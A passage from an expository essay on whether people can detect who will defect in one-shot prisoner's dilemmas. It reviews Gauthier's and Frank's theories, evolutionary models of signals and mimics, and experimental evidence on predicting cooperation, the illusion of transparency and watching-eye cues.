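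However, the remedy requires people to be much better at reading each other. Besides seeing whether someone keeps her word, they must see whom else she would deal with, and whom those people would deal with in turn.

### Emotions that are hard to fake

Gauthier says little about how anyone could recognize a constrained maximizer. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) answers that emotions reveal a person's character. He observes that a blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but that "there can be great advantage in being known to be a blusher" in situations that require trust.

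Frank treats a conscience as a commitment device. Someone whose guilt about cheating would outweigh c doesn't want to defect even when nobody could catch her. If others can see that she is like this, they will offer her opportunities they would deny to a calculating person. She doesn't feel guilt in order to get these opportunities, and the device would not work if she did.

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), Frank argues that such signals are informative because people can't easily produce them at will. He draws on the psychologist Paul Ekman's finding that few people can deliberately move certain facial muscles that tense involuntarily in grief or fear. He also suggests that the signals began as by-products. Blushing could be informative without having evolved to signal honesty, as long as it accompanied a state of mind that observers wanted to know about.

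Defectors can survive because inspecting people closely takes effort. In Frank's example, two cooperators get 4 each and two defectors get 2 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. A cooperator can give up 1 to inspect people carefully enough to be sure of finding another cooperator, which leaves her with 3. If she doesn't inspect, she pairs with whoever comes along and expects 4h, where h is the share of cooperators in the population.

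When the share of cooperators, h, is below 75 percent, a cooperator who pairs at random expects 4h, which is less than the 3 they get by inspecting partners. Cooperators therefore inspect and pair with one another, leaving the defectors to pair among themselves and get 2 each. Cooperators then increase, because Frank assumes that the more successful type grows. Above 75 percent, cooperators do better without inspecting, so everyone pairs at random. Defectors then average 2 + 4h and cooperators 4h, so defectors increase. The population settles at 75 percent cooperators.

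This is the game with b = 4 and c = 2, with 2 added to every payoff. If inspecting lowers a player's payoff by k, cooperators stop inspecting when their share of the population reaches 1 − k/b. At k = 0.4, the population settles at 90 percent cooperators, and if k were 0, no defectors would survive. If k were above 2, cooperators who inspected would earn less than defectors, and cooperation would die out.

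Frank's payoffs are six times Gauthier's, so both models describe the same game, yet rare cooperators struggle in Gauthier's model and flourish in Frank's. The results differ because Gauthier's players must deal with whomever they are assigned, while Frank's can keep looking until they find a cooperator, and searching lowers their payoff no more when cooperators are rare. Gauthier's model is probably more realistic for an honest person surrounded by cheats.

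### Secret handshakes and visible preferences

Frank and Gauthier both compare how well different characters do. Evolutionary game theorists also ask whether a character would spread and then last, given that other characters may arise to exploit it.

Arthur Robson's *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games: Darwin, Nash and the Secret Handshake* (1990) begins with a population of defectors. A few mutants appear who give a signal nobody else uses. They cooperate with anyone who gives it back and defect against everybody else. Ordinary defectors get 0 against everyone, while the mutants get 0 against defectors and b − c against each other, so the mutants spread. Unlike Gauthier's first constrained maximizers, they lose nothing while they are rare, because no defector has learned the signal.

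In the prisoner's dilemma, mutants who use Robson's secret handshake to recognize and cooperate with one another succeed only temporarily. Once the signal is common, a mutant who gives it and then defects gets b where the others get b − c, and his descendants take over. The handshake has a more lasting effect in games like the stag hunt, where a player who expects her partner to cooperate does best by cooperating too, so a mimic gains nothing by defecting.

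In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya study what happens when players can sometimes see what their opponents want. Each player chooses according to her own tastes, but whether those tastes spread depends on the money or offspring she gains. She either sees her opponent's tastes correctly or sees nothing, and she always knows which. They find that when tastes are fully visible, only efficient outcomes can be stable, which rules out mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. When tastes are invisible, stable outcomes must be Nash equilibria, so mutual defection is the only outcome that can be stable in that game. For outcomes in which nobody randomizes, the first result largely holds when tastes are almost always visible, and the second when they are almost never visible. But an inefficient equilibrium that is stable when tastes are invisible may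 become unstable if there is even a slight chance of seeing them.

A simple case shows why. Imagine players who like to cooperate with cooperators and to defect against defectors. Among ordinary defectors, they defect and lose nothing. Suppose that each of two such players independently recognizes the other with probability π and cooperates if she does. Each then expects π(b − c), which is more than the defectors' 0 however small π is. (Their taste for mutual cooperation must be strong enough to justify the risk that the other hasn't recognized them.)

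Once nearly everyone shares their tastes, these players might begin to cooperate with anyone they can't read, which would make it harder to keep selfish people out. A selfish newcomer would then get b unless his opponent detects that he is selfish, so his expected payoff would be (1 − π)b, while the others get b − c. He does worse than they do only if πb > c. This is Capraro and Halpern's condition again, with β = 1 and the actual probability of detection in place of the believed one.

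David Levine and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in *The Evolution of Cooperation through Imitation* (2007), assume that people usually copy others and rarely invent new behavior, and that a player has some chance of recognizing whether her opponent follows the same rule as she does. The rules that do well in the long run are generous to their own followers and hostile to everyone else. Roughly speaking, a rule prevails if it beats each rival when the population is split evenly between the two. If the rule is to trust people who seem to follow it and the rival is to always defect, this is Gauthier's condition with r = ½. So when b = 2c, people must again trust their own kind more than three times as often as they trust defectors.

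Juan Block and Levine extend the idea to *codes of conduct*, which specify how everyone should behave, including how to treat someone who appears to follow a different code. Suppose the code requires players to cooperate unless they see signs of a different code. If everybody follows it, each expects (1 − φ)(b − c). A lone defector expects (1 − α)b, so following the code is better when

(α − φ)b > (1 − φ)c.

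With b = 2c and a 10 percent false-alarm rate, followers must detect more than 55 percent of defectors. In *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games*, Block and Levine also consider players who meet repeatedly and can combine direct evidence of each other's intentions with what they learn from past play.

### The problem of mimics

Dekel and colleagues, Levine and Pesendorfer, and Block and Levine all fix in advance how well players can recognize each other. A critic can object that recognition would itself evolve. A defector who looks like a cooperator gets b from everyone who trusts him and never incurs c. Such defectors should therefore spread until the signal no longer distinguishes cooperators from defectors, as happened to Robson's handshake. Biologists call this the *greenbeard* problem, after an imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them kind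 to others with green beards. A mutant that had the beard but wasn't kind would do better than these carriers.

One reply is that honest signals are cheaper for honest people. Suppose looking trustworthy costs a cooperator k₁ and a defector k₂. In a population of cooperators, a mimic expects b − k₂ while the others get b − c − k₁, so mimics fail only if

k₂ − k₁ > c.

A signal doesn't help distinguish honest people from defectors if sending it lowers both types' payoffs equally. Faking it must lower a defector's payoff by more than sending it lowers an honest person's, and the difference must be at least what the defector saves by defecting.

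The emotions Frank describes could meet this requirement if the same guilt that makes someone cooperate also makes her blush. But Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, point out that any mutation that let defectors send the signal as easily as cooperators would spread. The more people rely on blushes, the more a liar gains from being able to produce or suppress one. Drawing on earlier theoretical work, Manson and colleagues add that even guilt and accurate predictions together cannot keep unconditional defectors from invading.

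The other reply is that detection can keep up with mimics, even though new ones will keep appearing. Gauthier says that a constrained maximizer must develop and use her ability to read others, since she will gain little from her disposition without it. Manson and colleagues report that an evolutionary arms race between deceptive signalers and skeptical observers could produce frequent cooperation with occasional exploitation. Observers who learn to spot the current deception do better, which then favors a new deception, and the cycle repeats.

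This reply is better because it doesn't need a signal that nobody will ever learn to fake. Cooperators can also survive a good deal of deception. When b = 2c and 90 percent of people are constrained maximizers who trust each other nine times out of ten, they still do better than defectors if defectors fool them less than about 43 percent of the time. But the arms race doesn't guarantee that deception stays below this limit. Only observation can settle whether deception is currently ahead, and if it is, cooperation among strangers must have some other explanation.

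### Acquiring a disposition and acting on it

Suppose a constrained maximizer meets someone who reads her correctly and cooperates. She could now gain c by defecting. Many philosophers grant that she was right to become the sort of person who cooperates here, but deny that cooperating is rational. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but that doesn't make what he does under its influence rational.

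Gauthier answers that a disposition is rational if having it serves a person's aims at least as well as any alternative would, and that an action is rational if it expresses such a disposition. He argues that people who follow a theory of maximizing in every choice end up worse off, by that theory's own standard, than people who follow one that requires keeping bargains. His critics reply that he has changed the meaning of "rational." They judge a disposition or an intention by the actions it leads to, and here it leads to giving up c for nothing.

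Uncomfortably, Gauthier's principle also implies that if someone benefits from being the kind of person who always retaliates, it is rational for her to retaliate even after her threat has failed and retaliation can only do harm. In "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984), Gauthier accepted this conclusion for nuclear deterrence. He later retreated from it in "Assure and Threaten" (1994), where he argued that a person should carry out a plan only if doing so will leave her better off than if she had never adopted it.

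Keeping a bargain passes this test, because a cooperator gets b − c and would have had 0 without the disposition that earned her partner's trust. Carrying out a threat that failed to deter a defector doesn't pass, because the punisher loses k and ends up worse off than if she had never made the threat. Gauthier's revised view therefore supports cooperating with cooperators, but not the costly fines and attacks that selfish players also have no reason to carry out.

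Frank avoids the problem because his honest person wants to cooperate. Once guilt outweighs c, defecting is no longer her best choice, so explaining why she keeps her word requires no special theory of rationality. Koons notes that a similar change in preferences, with an extreme aversion to breaking the rules, could only approximate Gauthier's constraint. The difference matters to philosophers who want to know whether someone with no taste for fairness has reason to be fair. A person's partners need only know that the disposition they saw will still be there when she acts.

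## Can people tell who is about to defect?

Gauthier's and Frank's arguments depend on how well people can read one another, and so does the condition for deterring a planned defection, (α − φ)βb > c. The theorists were mostly free to pick α and φ. Since the early 1990s, psychologists and economists have tried to measure this ability, usually by letting strangers meet, having them play a prisoner's dilemma for money, and asking each to predict what the others would do.

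### Half an hour of conversation

Most later experiments either copy or dispute one that Frank ran with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, published in 1993 as *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation*. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) sets out its methods alongside those of five later studies. Ninety-nine students talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that each would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. They could make promises, but nobody would enforce them. Players got $2 each if both cooperated and $1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $3 and the cooperator got nothing. The benefit of cooperation to the other player (b) was therefore twice its cost to the cooperator (c).

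The players cooperated in 73.7 percent of their 198 decisions. Predictions of cooperation were right 80.7 percent of the time, and predictions of defection 56.8 percent of the time. These percentages imply the following counts:

| | Cooperated | Defected |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to cooperate | 130 | 31 |
| Predicted to defect | 16 | 21 |

The players therefore detected 21 of 52 defections, which makes α about 0.40. They wrongly suspected 16 of 146 cooperators, which makes φ about 0.11. The difference, α − φ, is 0.29.

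### What "accurate" can mean

Whether that is a good performance depends on the comparison.

Observers beat *chance* if their predictions are right more often than the same predictions shuffled among the players. In this experiment, shuffled predictions would have been right about 65 percent of the time, and the real ones were right 76 percent of the time. Observers only need an α higher than their φ to beat chance.

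Observers beat the *base rate* if they do better than someone who ignores the individuals and always predicts the more common choice. Always predicting cooperation would have been right 146 times out of 198. The players, after talking for half an hour, were right 151 times. When most people cooperate, observers beat the base rate only if more than half of the people they predict will defect do so, and here 57 percent did.

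A potential defector's incentive depends on α − φ rather than on the percentage of correct predictions. To deter defection, α − φ must be larger than c/(βb), which is 0.68 if b is twice c and β is 0.74, the proportion of decisions that were cooperative. The players' α − φ was less than half of that.

An observer can also deter defection without beating the base rate. The middle observer from the earlier example of nervousness scores notices 69 percent of planned defections and suspects 31 percent of cooperators. If 80 percent of people cooperate, he is right 69 percent of the time. He would be right 80 percent of the time if he always predicted cooperation, but then he would deter nobody. When b is six times c, his actual judgments give people a reason to cooperate, because his α − φ of 0.38 is well above the 0.21 required.

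### When players know that a game is coming

Jeannette Brosig repeated the experiment in 2002 with 143 people, and Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt repeated it in 2012 with 158. In both studies, people talked in pairs for ten minutes, and b was twice c in the payoffs. Both studies reported predictions that beat chance.

Sparks and colleagues then ran three studies of their own. In the first, students talked in groups of three or four, and their predictions were no better than chance. The researchers wondered whether a small departure from the original method explained this, so they copied it more closely in the second study and found accuracy above chance. The third study, which was mainly about something else, produced the strongest result. Its players, unlike those in the other studies, knew that their partners would learn what they had done.

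These results are odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means that the odds of an observer predicting cooperation are twice as high for cooperators as for defectors, and a ratio of 1 means that the observer can't tell them apart.

| Study | Players | Predictions | Conversation | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Highest possible α − φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 143 | 394 | 10 minutes, pairs | 2.58 (1.67 to 4.00) | 0.23 |
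| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 60 | 168 | 25 minutes, groups of 3 or 4 | 0.90 (0.47 to 1.73) | 0 |
| Study 2 | 84 | 167 | 30 minutes, groups of 3 | 2.19 (1.03 to 4.64) | 0.19 |
| Study 3 | 158 | 283 | 10 to 20 minutes, groups of 2 or 3 | 4.00 (1.69 to 9.50) | 0.33 |
| All six studies combined | 702 | 1,368 | | 2.19 (1.34 to 3.57) | 0.19 |

The last column is not in the paper, but it follows from the odds ratios. An odds ratio doesn't determine α − φ, which also depends on how suspicious the observers are. It does set a ceiling. For a given odds ratio, the gap is widest when observers miss defectors exactly as often as they suspect cooperators, and it is then

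(√OR − 1)/(√OR + 1).

The ceiling is 0.19 for the six studies combined, and 0.07 and 0.31 at the two ends of the interval. Real observers probably fall short of the ceiling, because Sparks and colleagues found that people predicted cooperation too often and so mistook more defectors for cooperators than cooperators for defectors. When more than about 69 percent of people cooperate, an observer with the combined odds ratio cannot be right more often than someone who always predicts cooperation, however readily he suspects defection.

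Sparks and colleagues conclude that people can "see inside" one another. The evidence supports them if that means beating chance on average. But results vary across the six studies far more than sampling error would explain. By their own measure, nearly four-fifths of the variation reflects real differences between the studies. Half of the studies also come from one laboratory. An average of such different results is a poor guide to how accurate people will be in any particular setting.

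The analysis sensibly left out players who openly promised to defect, since everyone believed them and predicting their choice took no skill. It included some players who already knew each other, and it is unclear whether they were easier to read. Brosig's few acquainted pairs predicted each other perfectly, and excluding them lowers her odds ratio from 2.58 to 2.34. In the first of the new studies, though, acquaintances were right 70 percent of the time, compared with about 75 percent expected by chance.

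### Ten minutes of small talk

Manson and colleagues changed the design so that students talked before they knew they would play a game. They invited 105 students to a study called "Small Talk Among Strangers," put them in same-sex groups of three, and let them chat for ten minutes. The students then learned that they would play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the others in their group. Each player could keep $3 or transfer it, and the experimenters doubled any transfer, so b was again twice c. After choosing, the students guessed how the others had treated them and earned $1 for each correct guess.

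They cooperated in 136 of 206 decisions, or 66 percent. Of their 206 guesses, 109 were correct, when shuffled guesses would have produced 108.1.

Manson and colleagues don't report α and φ, but both can be calculated from their totals. The students must have guessed "defect" about 87 times. They caught 30 of the 70 defections and wrongly suspected 57 of the 136 cooperative choices, so α was 0.43 and φ was 0.42. Of the people they suspected, 34 percent had defected, the same percentage as in the whole group. Their suspicions were therefore no better than chance, and they would have earned more by guessing "cooperate" every time.

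Perhaps it is hard to judge people while trying to make a good impression on them, so Manson and colleagues also showed recordings of the conversations to outsiders. Seventy people watched without knowing what they would have to guess, and 228 of their 409 guesses were right, against 210.4 expected by chance. Another 35 people knew about the game before they watched, and they did no better than chance, with 213 of 411 guesses right.

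The result for the uninformed viewers just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It came entirely from people judging the opposite sex. Manson and colleagues had not predicted this pattern and noticed it only when they went back over the data, so it needs to be tested again with new data. Even at face value, the result is an α − φ of about 0.10, and these viewers were right 56 percent of the time, while always guessing "cooperate" would have been right 66 percent of the time.

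One result fits the worry about mimics. When the analysis controlled for students' own choices, they were more likely to expect cooperation from people who scored higher on a questionnaire about callous and manipulative traits. Manson and colleagues suggest that such people are good at being charming. The pattern was statistically significant in only one of their four versions of the analysis.

### Why the results differ

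The length of the conversation can't explain this, because Brosig and Reed's players also talked for only ten minutes. The payoffs can't either, since b was twice c in most of these experiments.

The announcement of the game is a better candidate explanation. Manson's students didn't know about the game while they chatted, so they could not have been planning to defect. They could only have given away their character. In the other experiments, players had a plan to conceal or reveal, and they could talk about it. Manson and colleagues say that this turns the detection of defectors into the detection of liars. A lie gives the listener more evidence than small talk does, and a player's avoidance of any promise is also evidence.

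Observers did better in announced games, even though Sparks and colleagues point out that announcing the game ought to make would-be defectors harder to spot, because they have a reason to pose as cooperators only when they know about it. This suggests that talking about the game helps observers more than deliberate concealment hurts them.

The announcement may not be the only factor. Manson and colleagues cite an experiment by David DeSteno and others in which strangers either talked face to face or exchanged messages online, then played an unannounced game. Those who had talked face to face predicted each other's choices better. In another unannounced game, run by Kikuchi and others in 1997, only people with a high general level of trust made accurate predictions.

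Another difference is that Manson's students made their own choice before guessing the other player's, while Reed's players predicted first. In Manson's study, 87 percent of the guesses matched what the students themselves had just done to that person. People who have just defected may prefer to believe that the other player did the same.

This habit of projecting one's own choice can also make people look perceptive when they aren't. Suppose some pairs use their ten minutes to agree to cooperate, while others take a dislike to each other and both defect. If every player predicts that her partner will do what she does, most predictions will be right even though nobody has detected anyone's intentions. Manson's students projected too, but they couldn't have made an agreement about a game they hadn't heard of. In announced games, an odds ratio can't separate the accuracy due to agreement from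 the accuracy due to detection. The difference matters a great deal to the theory, because a partner who projects will miss the defector who breaks an agreement.

### Smiles, gestures and photographs

If people do reveal that they are about to defect, Frank's theory suggests that they do so through emotional expressions. In Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt's experiment, players who smiled while promising to cooperate were more likely to keep their word than players who showed contempt.

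Deng, Hosseini and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling the relation between altruistic cooperativeness trait, smiles, and cooperation*, studied Duchenne smiles, which involve the muscles around the eyes and which few people can produce at will. Ninety students in Tokyo first decided how much of a small sum to give to a stranger they would never meet. Then they talked in pairs for ten minutes and made the same decision about their partner. They gave 57 percent of the money to the stranger and 75 percent to the partner. Students who had shown more Duchenne smiles gave their partners more, but the link disappeared once Deng and colleagues controlled for how much each student had given the stranger.

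Deng and colleagues conclude that researchers should reconsider the smile's role as a signal of cooperative intent. That may be too harsh, because a partner who doesn't know how someone behaved in an earlier, secret game could still learn something useful from her smile. The result suggests he would learn about her general generosity but little about her plan for this particular game. The experiment tested whether the signal was there but didn't test whether partners noticed it.

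Gestures have fared worse as predictors. DeSteno and his colleagues found that people who more often crossed their arms, leaned back, or touched their hands or face later shared less with a stranger. Manson and colleagues used DeSteno's coding instructions to count the same four gestures in their own recordings. The gestures predicted neither who defected nor whom anyone suspected.

Axel Ockenfels and Reinhard Selten published a related experiment on bargaining in 2000. Pairs bargained face to face, each person privately knowing whether he had a cost to bear, while onlookers tried to tell who had one. The onlookers did slightly better than chance. Ockenfels and Selten could explain this by the course of the bargaining alone, without assuming that anyone's face or manner gave him away.

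Other studies ask people to judge players from photographs, without any conversation. Verplaetse, Vanneste and Braeckman (2007) used pictures taken as players made their decisions, when a revealing expression would be most likely. Some studies using such pictures report better detection than with ordinary portraits, but Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano (2024), in *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced*, describe the evidence as mixed.

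In their own online experiment, 300 people each saw 20 ordinary portraits of players from an earlier prisoner's dilemma, all with neutral expressions. Half of the players had cooperated, and the raters knew this, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time on average. Raters earned 20 pence each time they correctly judged whether a player had cooperated. They were right 50.8 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

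Lohse and colleagues see more in the details than this, but two of their findings look weaker because raters said "cooperator" slightly more than half the time. Raters identified cooperators significantly more often than chance, at 53.7 percent, and defectors less often, at 47.9 percent. Someone guessing blindly with the same lean would get about 53 percent of the cooperators and 47 percent of the defectors right. Raters judged 48 percent of defectors (α = 0.48) and 46 percent of cooperators (φ = 0.46) to be defectors.

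They also report large differences in ability, because the best rater got 16 right and the worst only 5, but guessing would produce about the same spread. If 300 people tossed coins, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 2.2, the same as the raters', and one or two of them would be expected to reach 16.

Raters who had to answer within five seconds were right 51.8 percent of the time, compared with 49.9 percent for those who had to wait at least five seconds. Lohse and colleagues suggest that snap judgments may be more accurate, but the difference is not statistically significant across all the photographs.

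The raters' choices partly reflected shared ideas about what a cooperator looks like. They trusted older and more symmetrical faces, along with more feminine women, and distrusted more masculine men. Of these features, only age was related to how the people in the photographs had played. The raters' agreement about who looks trustworthy is therefore not evidence that people can tell who will defect.

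### Automatic prediction from video

Software can measure movements in every frame of a recording, including those that people overlook. In *Incorporating Emotion Perception into Opponent Modeling for Social Dilemmas*, Hoegen, Stratou and Gratch (2017) recorded pairs who played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma over a silent video link. Software rated six facial movements in the seconds after each round's result appeared. The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict choices in the next round, using data from 296 players whose faces the software could track reliably.

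| Basis of the prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Facial expressions alone | 58.1% |
| Always predicting cooperation | 60.1% |
| Assuming each player copies the other's last move | 70.8% |
| Record of earlier moves | 74.2% |
| Earlier moves and facial expressions | 74.4% |

Predictions from expressions alone were less accurate than the base rate, and adding expressions to the record of earlier moves raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Hoegen and colleagues found that expressions still made a statistically significant contribution, and that they were more useful after a defection than after mutual cooperation.

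This is only indirect evidence about detecting intentions, because the model predicted a player's next move from his partner's face rather than his own. It measures how people respond to the expressions they see. For example, a player who had just exploited someone was more likely to cooperate in the next round if his victim smiled. Hoegen and colleagues used the model to simulate an opponent and searched for the most profitable combination of moves and expressions against it. A player who kept a neutral face could earn at most 70 points out of 100, but one who chose her expressions could earn 90 by defecting in eight of the ten rounds. They caution that real people would probably catch on, but the simulation illustrates how a mimic could profit by controlling her expressions.

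### Spotting who will punish

Deterrence also depends on whether potential defectors can tell who would retaliate. A threat of costly punishment is more credible if others can see that the person making it would be angry enough to carry it out.

Boris van Leeuwen and his colleagues tested this in *Predictably Angry* (2018) with the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything, so a responder who turns down a low offer punishes the proposer but also gives up her own share. The experimenters photographed the responders before telling them about the game. They later showed other people pairs of photographs, each with one responder who had rejected a low offer and one who had accepted one. The observers picked out the person who had rejected the offer more often than they would have by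 guessing.

This finding supports Frank's idea that a temper can work as a visible commitment. But someone deciding whether to cheat a stranger has to judge one person, which is harder than choosing between two photographs. Observers in the paired task know that exactly one of the two people is a punisher, a guarantee they would not have outside the laboratory.

### Are people accurate enough to deter defection?

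The value of α − φ needed for deterrence is c/(βb). The table gives this value for several games and levels of expected cooperation, including the 66 percent that Manson and colleagues observed.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.66 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 2c | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| b = 3c | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| b = 6c | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| b = 10c | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

No group of observers comes near the figures in the top row, which describes the game most of them played. For Frank, Gilovich and Regan's players, α − φ is 0.29, which would deter defection only if b were at least 4.6 times c, taking β as the cooperation rate in their experiment. For the six studies combined, α − φ is at most 0.19, so with β at 0.66, b would have to be almost eight times c. For Manson's students and Lohse's raters, α − φ is so close to zero that no realistic benefit would deter defection.

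The requirement is slightly easier to meet if people judge each other's character rather than their plans. Frank's players trusted 89 percent of the cooperators they met and 60 percent of the defectors. With 74 percent of people cooperating, the condition for constrained maximizers implies that a cooperative character would be worth having if b were more than about 3.7 times c, which is still nearly double the ratio in the experiment.

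Most players in these experiments still cooperated. Capraro and Halpern's theory can account for this because their α is only a player's belief about the chance of being noticed, but that belief would have to be far too high. In Frank's experiment, suppose a player expected 74 percent of the others to cooperate and had no fear of being mistaken for a defector. For cooperation to be worthwhile, she would have had to believe that her chance of being noticed if she defected was at least 68 percent. The true figure was about 40 percent. Either people greatly overestimate how visible their intentions are, or most of them cooperated for some other reason, such as having promised to.

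Several features of the experiments could make people look less perceptive than they are. Observers had to make a prediction about everyone, while in ordinary life they can wait until they feel sure. Sparks and colleagues found some evidence that people were more confident when they were right. If people acted only on strong suspicions, they would be right more often when they acted, but they would also miss more defectors. Most of the players were also strangers, and people who have dealt with each other before can use the sort of record that made Hoegen's predictions much better.

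The experiments also compare predictions with what players finally did, not with what they intended during the conversation. A player who meant to cooperate while she was talking, but changed her mind alone at the computer, counts as a defector whom the others failed to detect, even though she had not yet made a plan they could notice. For deterrence, it is still right to count her as a miss because, like the chief executive who can change course alone, she had nothing to fear from others reading her intentions.

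## Does being visible make people cooperate?

Observers miss too many defectors to deter a selfish player at ordinary stakes, but potential defectors may not know this. If people overestimate how visible they are, they may cooperate out of a groundless fear of being caught, and making them feel more exposed should make them cooperate more.

### The illusion of transparency

In *The illusion of transparency* (1998), the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Kenneth Savitsky and Victoria Medvec reported that people overestimate how well others can discern their internal states. They suggested that people start from their own vivid experience and don't adjust enough for others not having it.

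*The Illusion of Transparency* (You Are Not So Smart, 2010), a popular account of the research, describes an experiment in which Cornell students answered questions aloud. A label that only the speaker could see told her whether to lie. Audience members could win prizes by picking out the liar from five speakers. Liars expected about half the audience to catch them, but only about a quarter did.

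If a quarter of the audience picked the liar, the rest accused one of the four truthful speakers, so on average about 19 percent suspected each truthful speaker. The true gap between the detection rate α and the false-alarm rate φ was therefore about 0.06. If half the audience had caught the liar, the gap would have been 0.375, six times as wide. For someone who expects 66 percent of people to cooperate, a gap of 0.375 deters defection once b is about four times c, but the true gap deters it only once b is about 24 times c.

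In another experiment, students tried to hide their expressions while tasting 15 drinks, five of them disgusting. They expected about half of the ten people who watched the recordings to notice their disgust, and about a third did. An observer who picked five drinks at random would have done about as well.

Negotiation is closer to the situations that interest game theorists. Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec (2003) found that negotiators who tried to conceal their preferences thought they had given away more than they had. Experienced negotiators who wanted to convey some of their preferences also overestimated how well their partners understood them. Someone who makes both mistakes will overestimate how easily others can tell whether she is a cooperator or a defector, so defecting will look riskier to her than it is.

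*Lying about money and game points by men and women* describes a similar combination. Its review of earlier research reports that people overestimate how convincingly they tell the truth but rate their own lying as average or worse. Observers distinguish lies from truth with about 54 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If half of the statements are lies, that accuracy implies an α − φ of only 0.08.

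However, the illusion is more reliable in some experiments than in others. In a later series with a similar lying game, truth-tellers overestimated how many people would believe them, but liars did not overestimate how many would catch them. Other experimenters found that people overestimated how many would take them for the liar. If people expect suspicion even when they are honest, their φ rises along with their α, and they have less reason to cooperate.

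The illusion may also be too small to explain the cooperation in Frank's experiment with Gilovich and Regan. A selfish player there would cooperate only if she put her chance of being noticed at 68 percent or more. If she put it at 50 percent, as the Cornell liars did, b would have to be 2.7 times c, but it was only twice c. The liars also spoke in front of an audience and overestimated how much it could detect, whereas a player at an anonymous computer would have to imagine that others could detect anything at all.

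Savitsky and Gilovich found in 2003 that explaining the illusion of transparency to people can weaken it. They told some people about to give a speech that their nervousness would be less obvious than they expected. Those speakers felt less stressed, and audiences thought they were more composed. Experimenters could give players the same explanation before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. If fear of detection sustains cooperation, players who hear the explanation should cooperate less.

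### Watching eyes

Other researchers have tried to make people feel more exposed by showing them pictures of eyes. A picture can't observe anyone, so it changes neither the payoffs nor the true chance of detection.

Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts ran the best-known experiment in a university coffee room where people paid for drinks through an honesty box (*Cues of Being Watched Enhance Cooperation in a Real-World Setting*, 2006). The researchers changed the picture above the price list each week for ten weeks, alternating between eyes and flowers. In the weeks with eyes, people paid nearly three times as much for what they drank. The difference is large, but it comes from one room and five weeks of each type of picture.

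In *Eyes Are on Us, but Nobody Cares* (2010), Ernst Fehr and Frédéric Schneider used a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return. Pictures of eyes didn't change how much people returned, but people returned much more when they could earn a reputation that would benefit them in later dealings.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, also disagree, though they cover different behavior. Stefanie Northover and her colleagues, in *Artificial Surveillance Cues Do Not Increase Generosity* (2017), found that images of eyes did not increase how much people gave or how many people gave anything. Keith Dear, Kevin Dutton and Elaine Fox, in *Do "Watching Eyes" Influence Antisocial Behavior?* (2019), combined 15 experiments on antisocial behavior, such as littering and theft, and found that the images reduced the risk of such behavior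 by 35 percent.

Perhaps people worry more about being caught doing something wrong than about looking ungenerous. The experiments on antisocial behavior may also hold up less well as others repeat them. The discouraging results on generosity are more relevant to explaining cooperation in laboratory games.

Even if the effect were reliable, we could learn little from it about retaliation, because in many of these experiments one person decides how much to give another, who cannot respond. In those experiments, eyes could increase giving only by making the giver worry about what people think of her, which is the other reason Capraro and Halpern give for caring about translucency. A picture of eyes also does not suggest that anyone can see a person's plan before she acts on it.

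### Cooperating while the other choice is unknown

Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky came closer to studying retaliation in *Thinking through Uncertainty* (1992), though that was not their aim. They had 80 Princeton students play a series of computer games, including several prisoner's dilemmas, against a different opponent each time. Sometimes the students learned the opponent's choice before making their own.

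| What the student knew | Rate of cooperation |
|---|---|
| The other player had defected | 3% |
| The other player had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the other player's choice | 37% |

These rates are hard to explain if players are opaque. A student who didn't know the other's choice still knew it was either cooperation or defection. If she would defect in either case, she should also defect without knowing which it was. Yet in about a quarter of the comparisons, a student defected against each known choice and cooperated when the choice was unknown. Shu Li and John Taplin found a weaker pattern in 2002, with cooperation rates of 17, 34 and 40 percent.

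Altruism doesn't explain the pattern well either, because someone who wants to benefit a cooperative partner should be most willing to do so once she knows he has cooperated.

Translucency can explain why players cooperate less when they already know the other's choice, since they no longer have to worry that the other will react to theirs. In a typical game of Shafir and Tversky's, mutual cooperation paid 75 points each and mutual defection 30, while a lone defector got 85 and the other player 25. Suppose a student intended to cooperate and expected half of the others to do so. She would do better by cooperating if she believed the chance (α) that the other player would detect a switch to defection, and defect in response, was above about 27 percent. A belief of that size is well within the range of the illusion of transparency, the tendency to overestimate how well others can read our intentions.

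Shafir and Tversky had a different explanation, which they called *quasi-magical thinking*. People sometimes act as though their choice could influence the other player's, even though they don't really believe it can. While the outcome is open, a student may feel that by cooperating she is doing her part to bring about mutual cooperation. Once she knows what the other player has done, she no longer has that reason to cooperate. Unlike a translucent player, she needs no theory of how he could find out what she intends.

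An experimenter could separate the two explanations by having the other player choose first and keep his choice secret. A translucent player who understands this should defect, because the other player can no longer react. A player engaged in quasi-magical thinking might still cooperate, because she doesn't yet know the outcome. Michael Morris, Damien Sim and Vittorio Girotto studied this timing in *Distinguishing Sources of Cooperation in the One-Round Prisoner's Dilemma* (1998) and found more cooperation when the other player had yet to choose.

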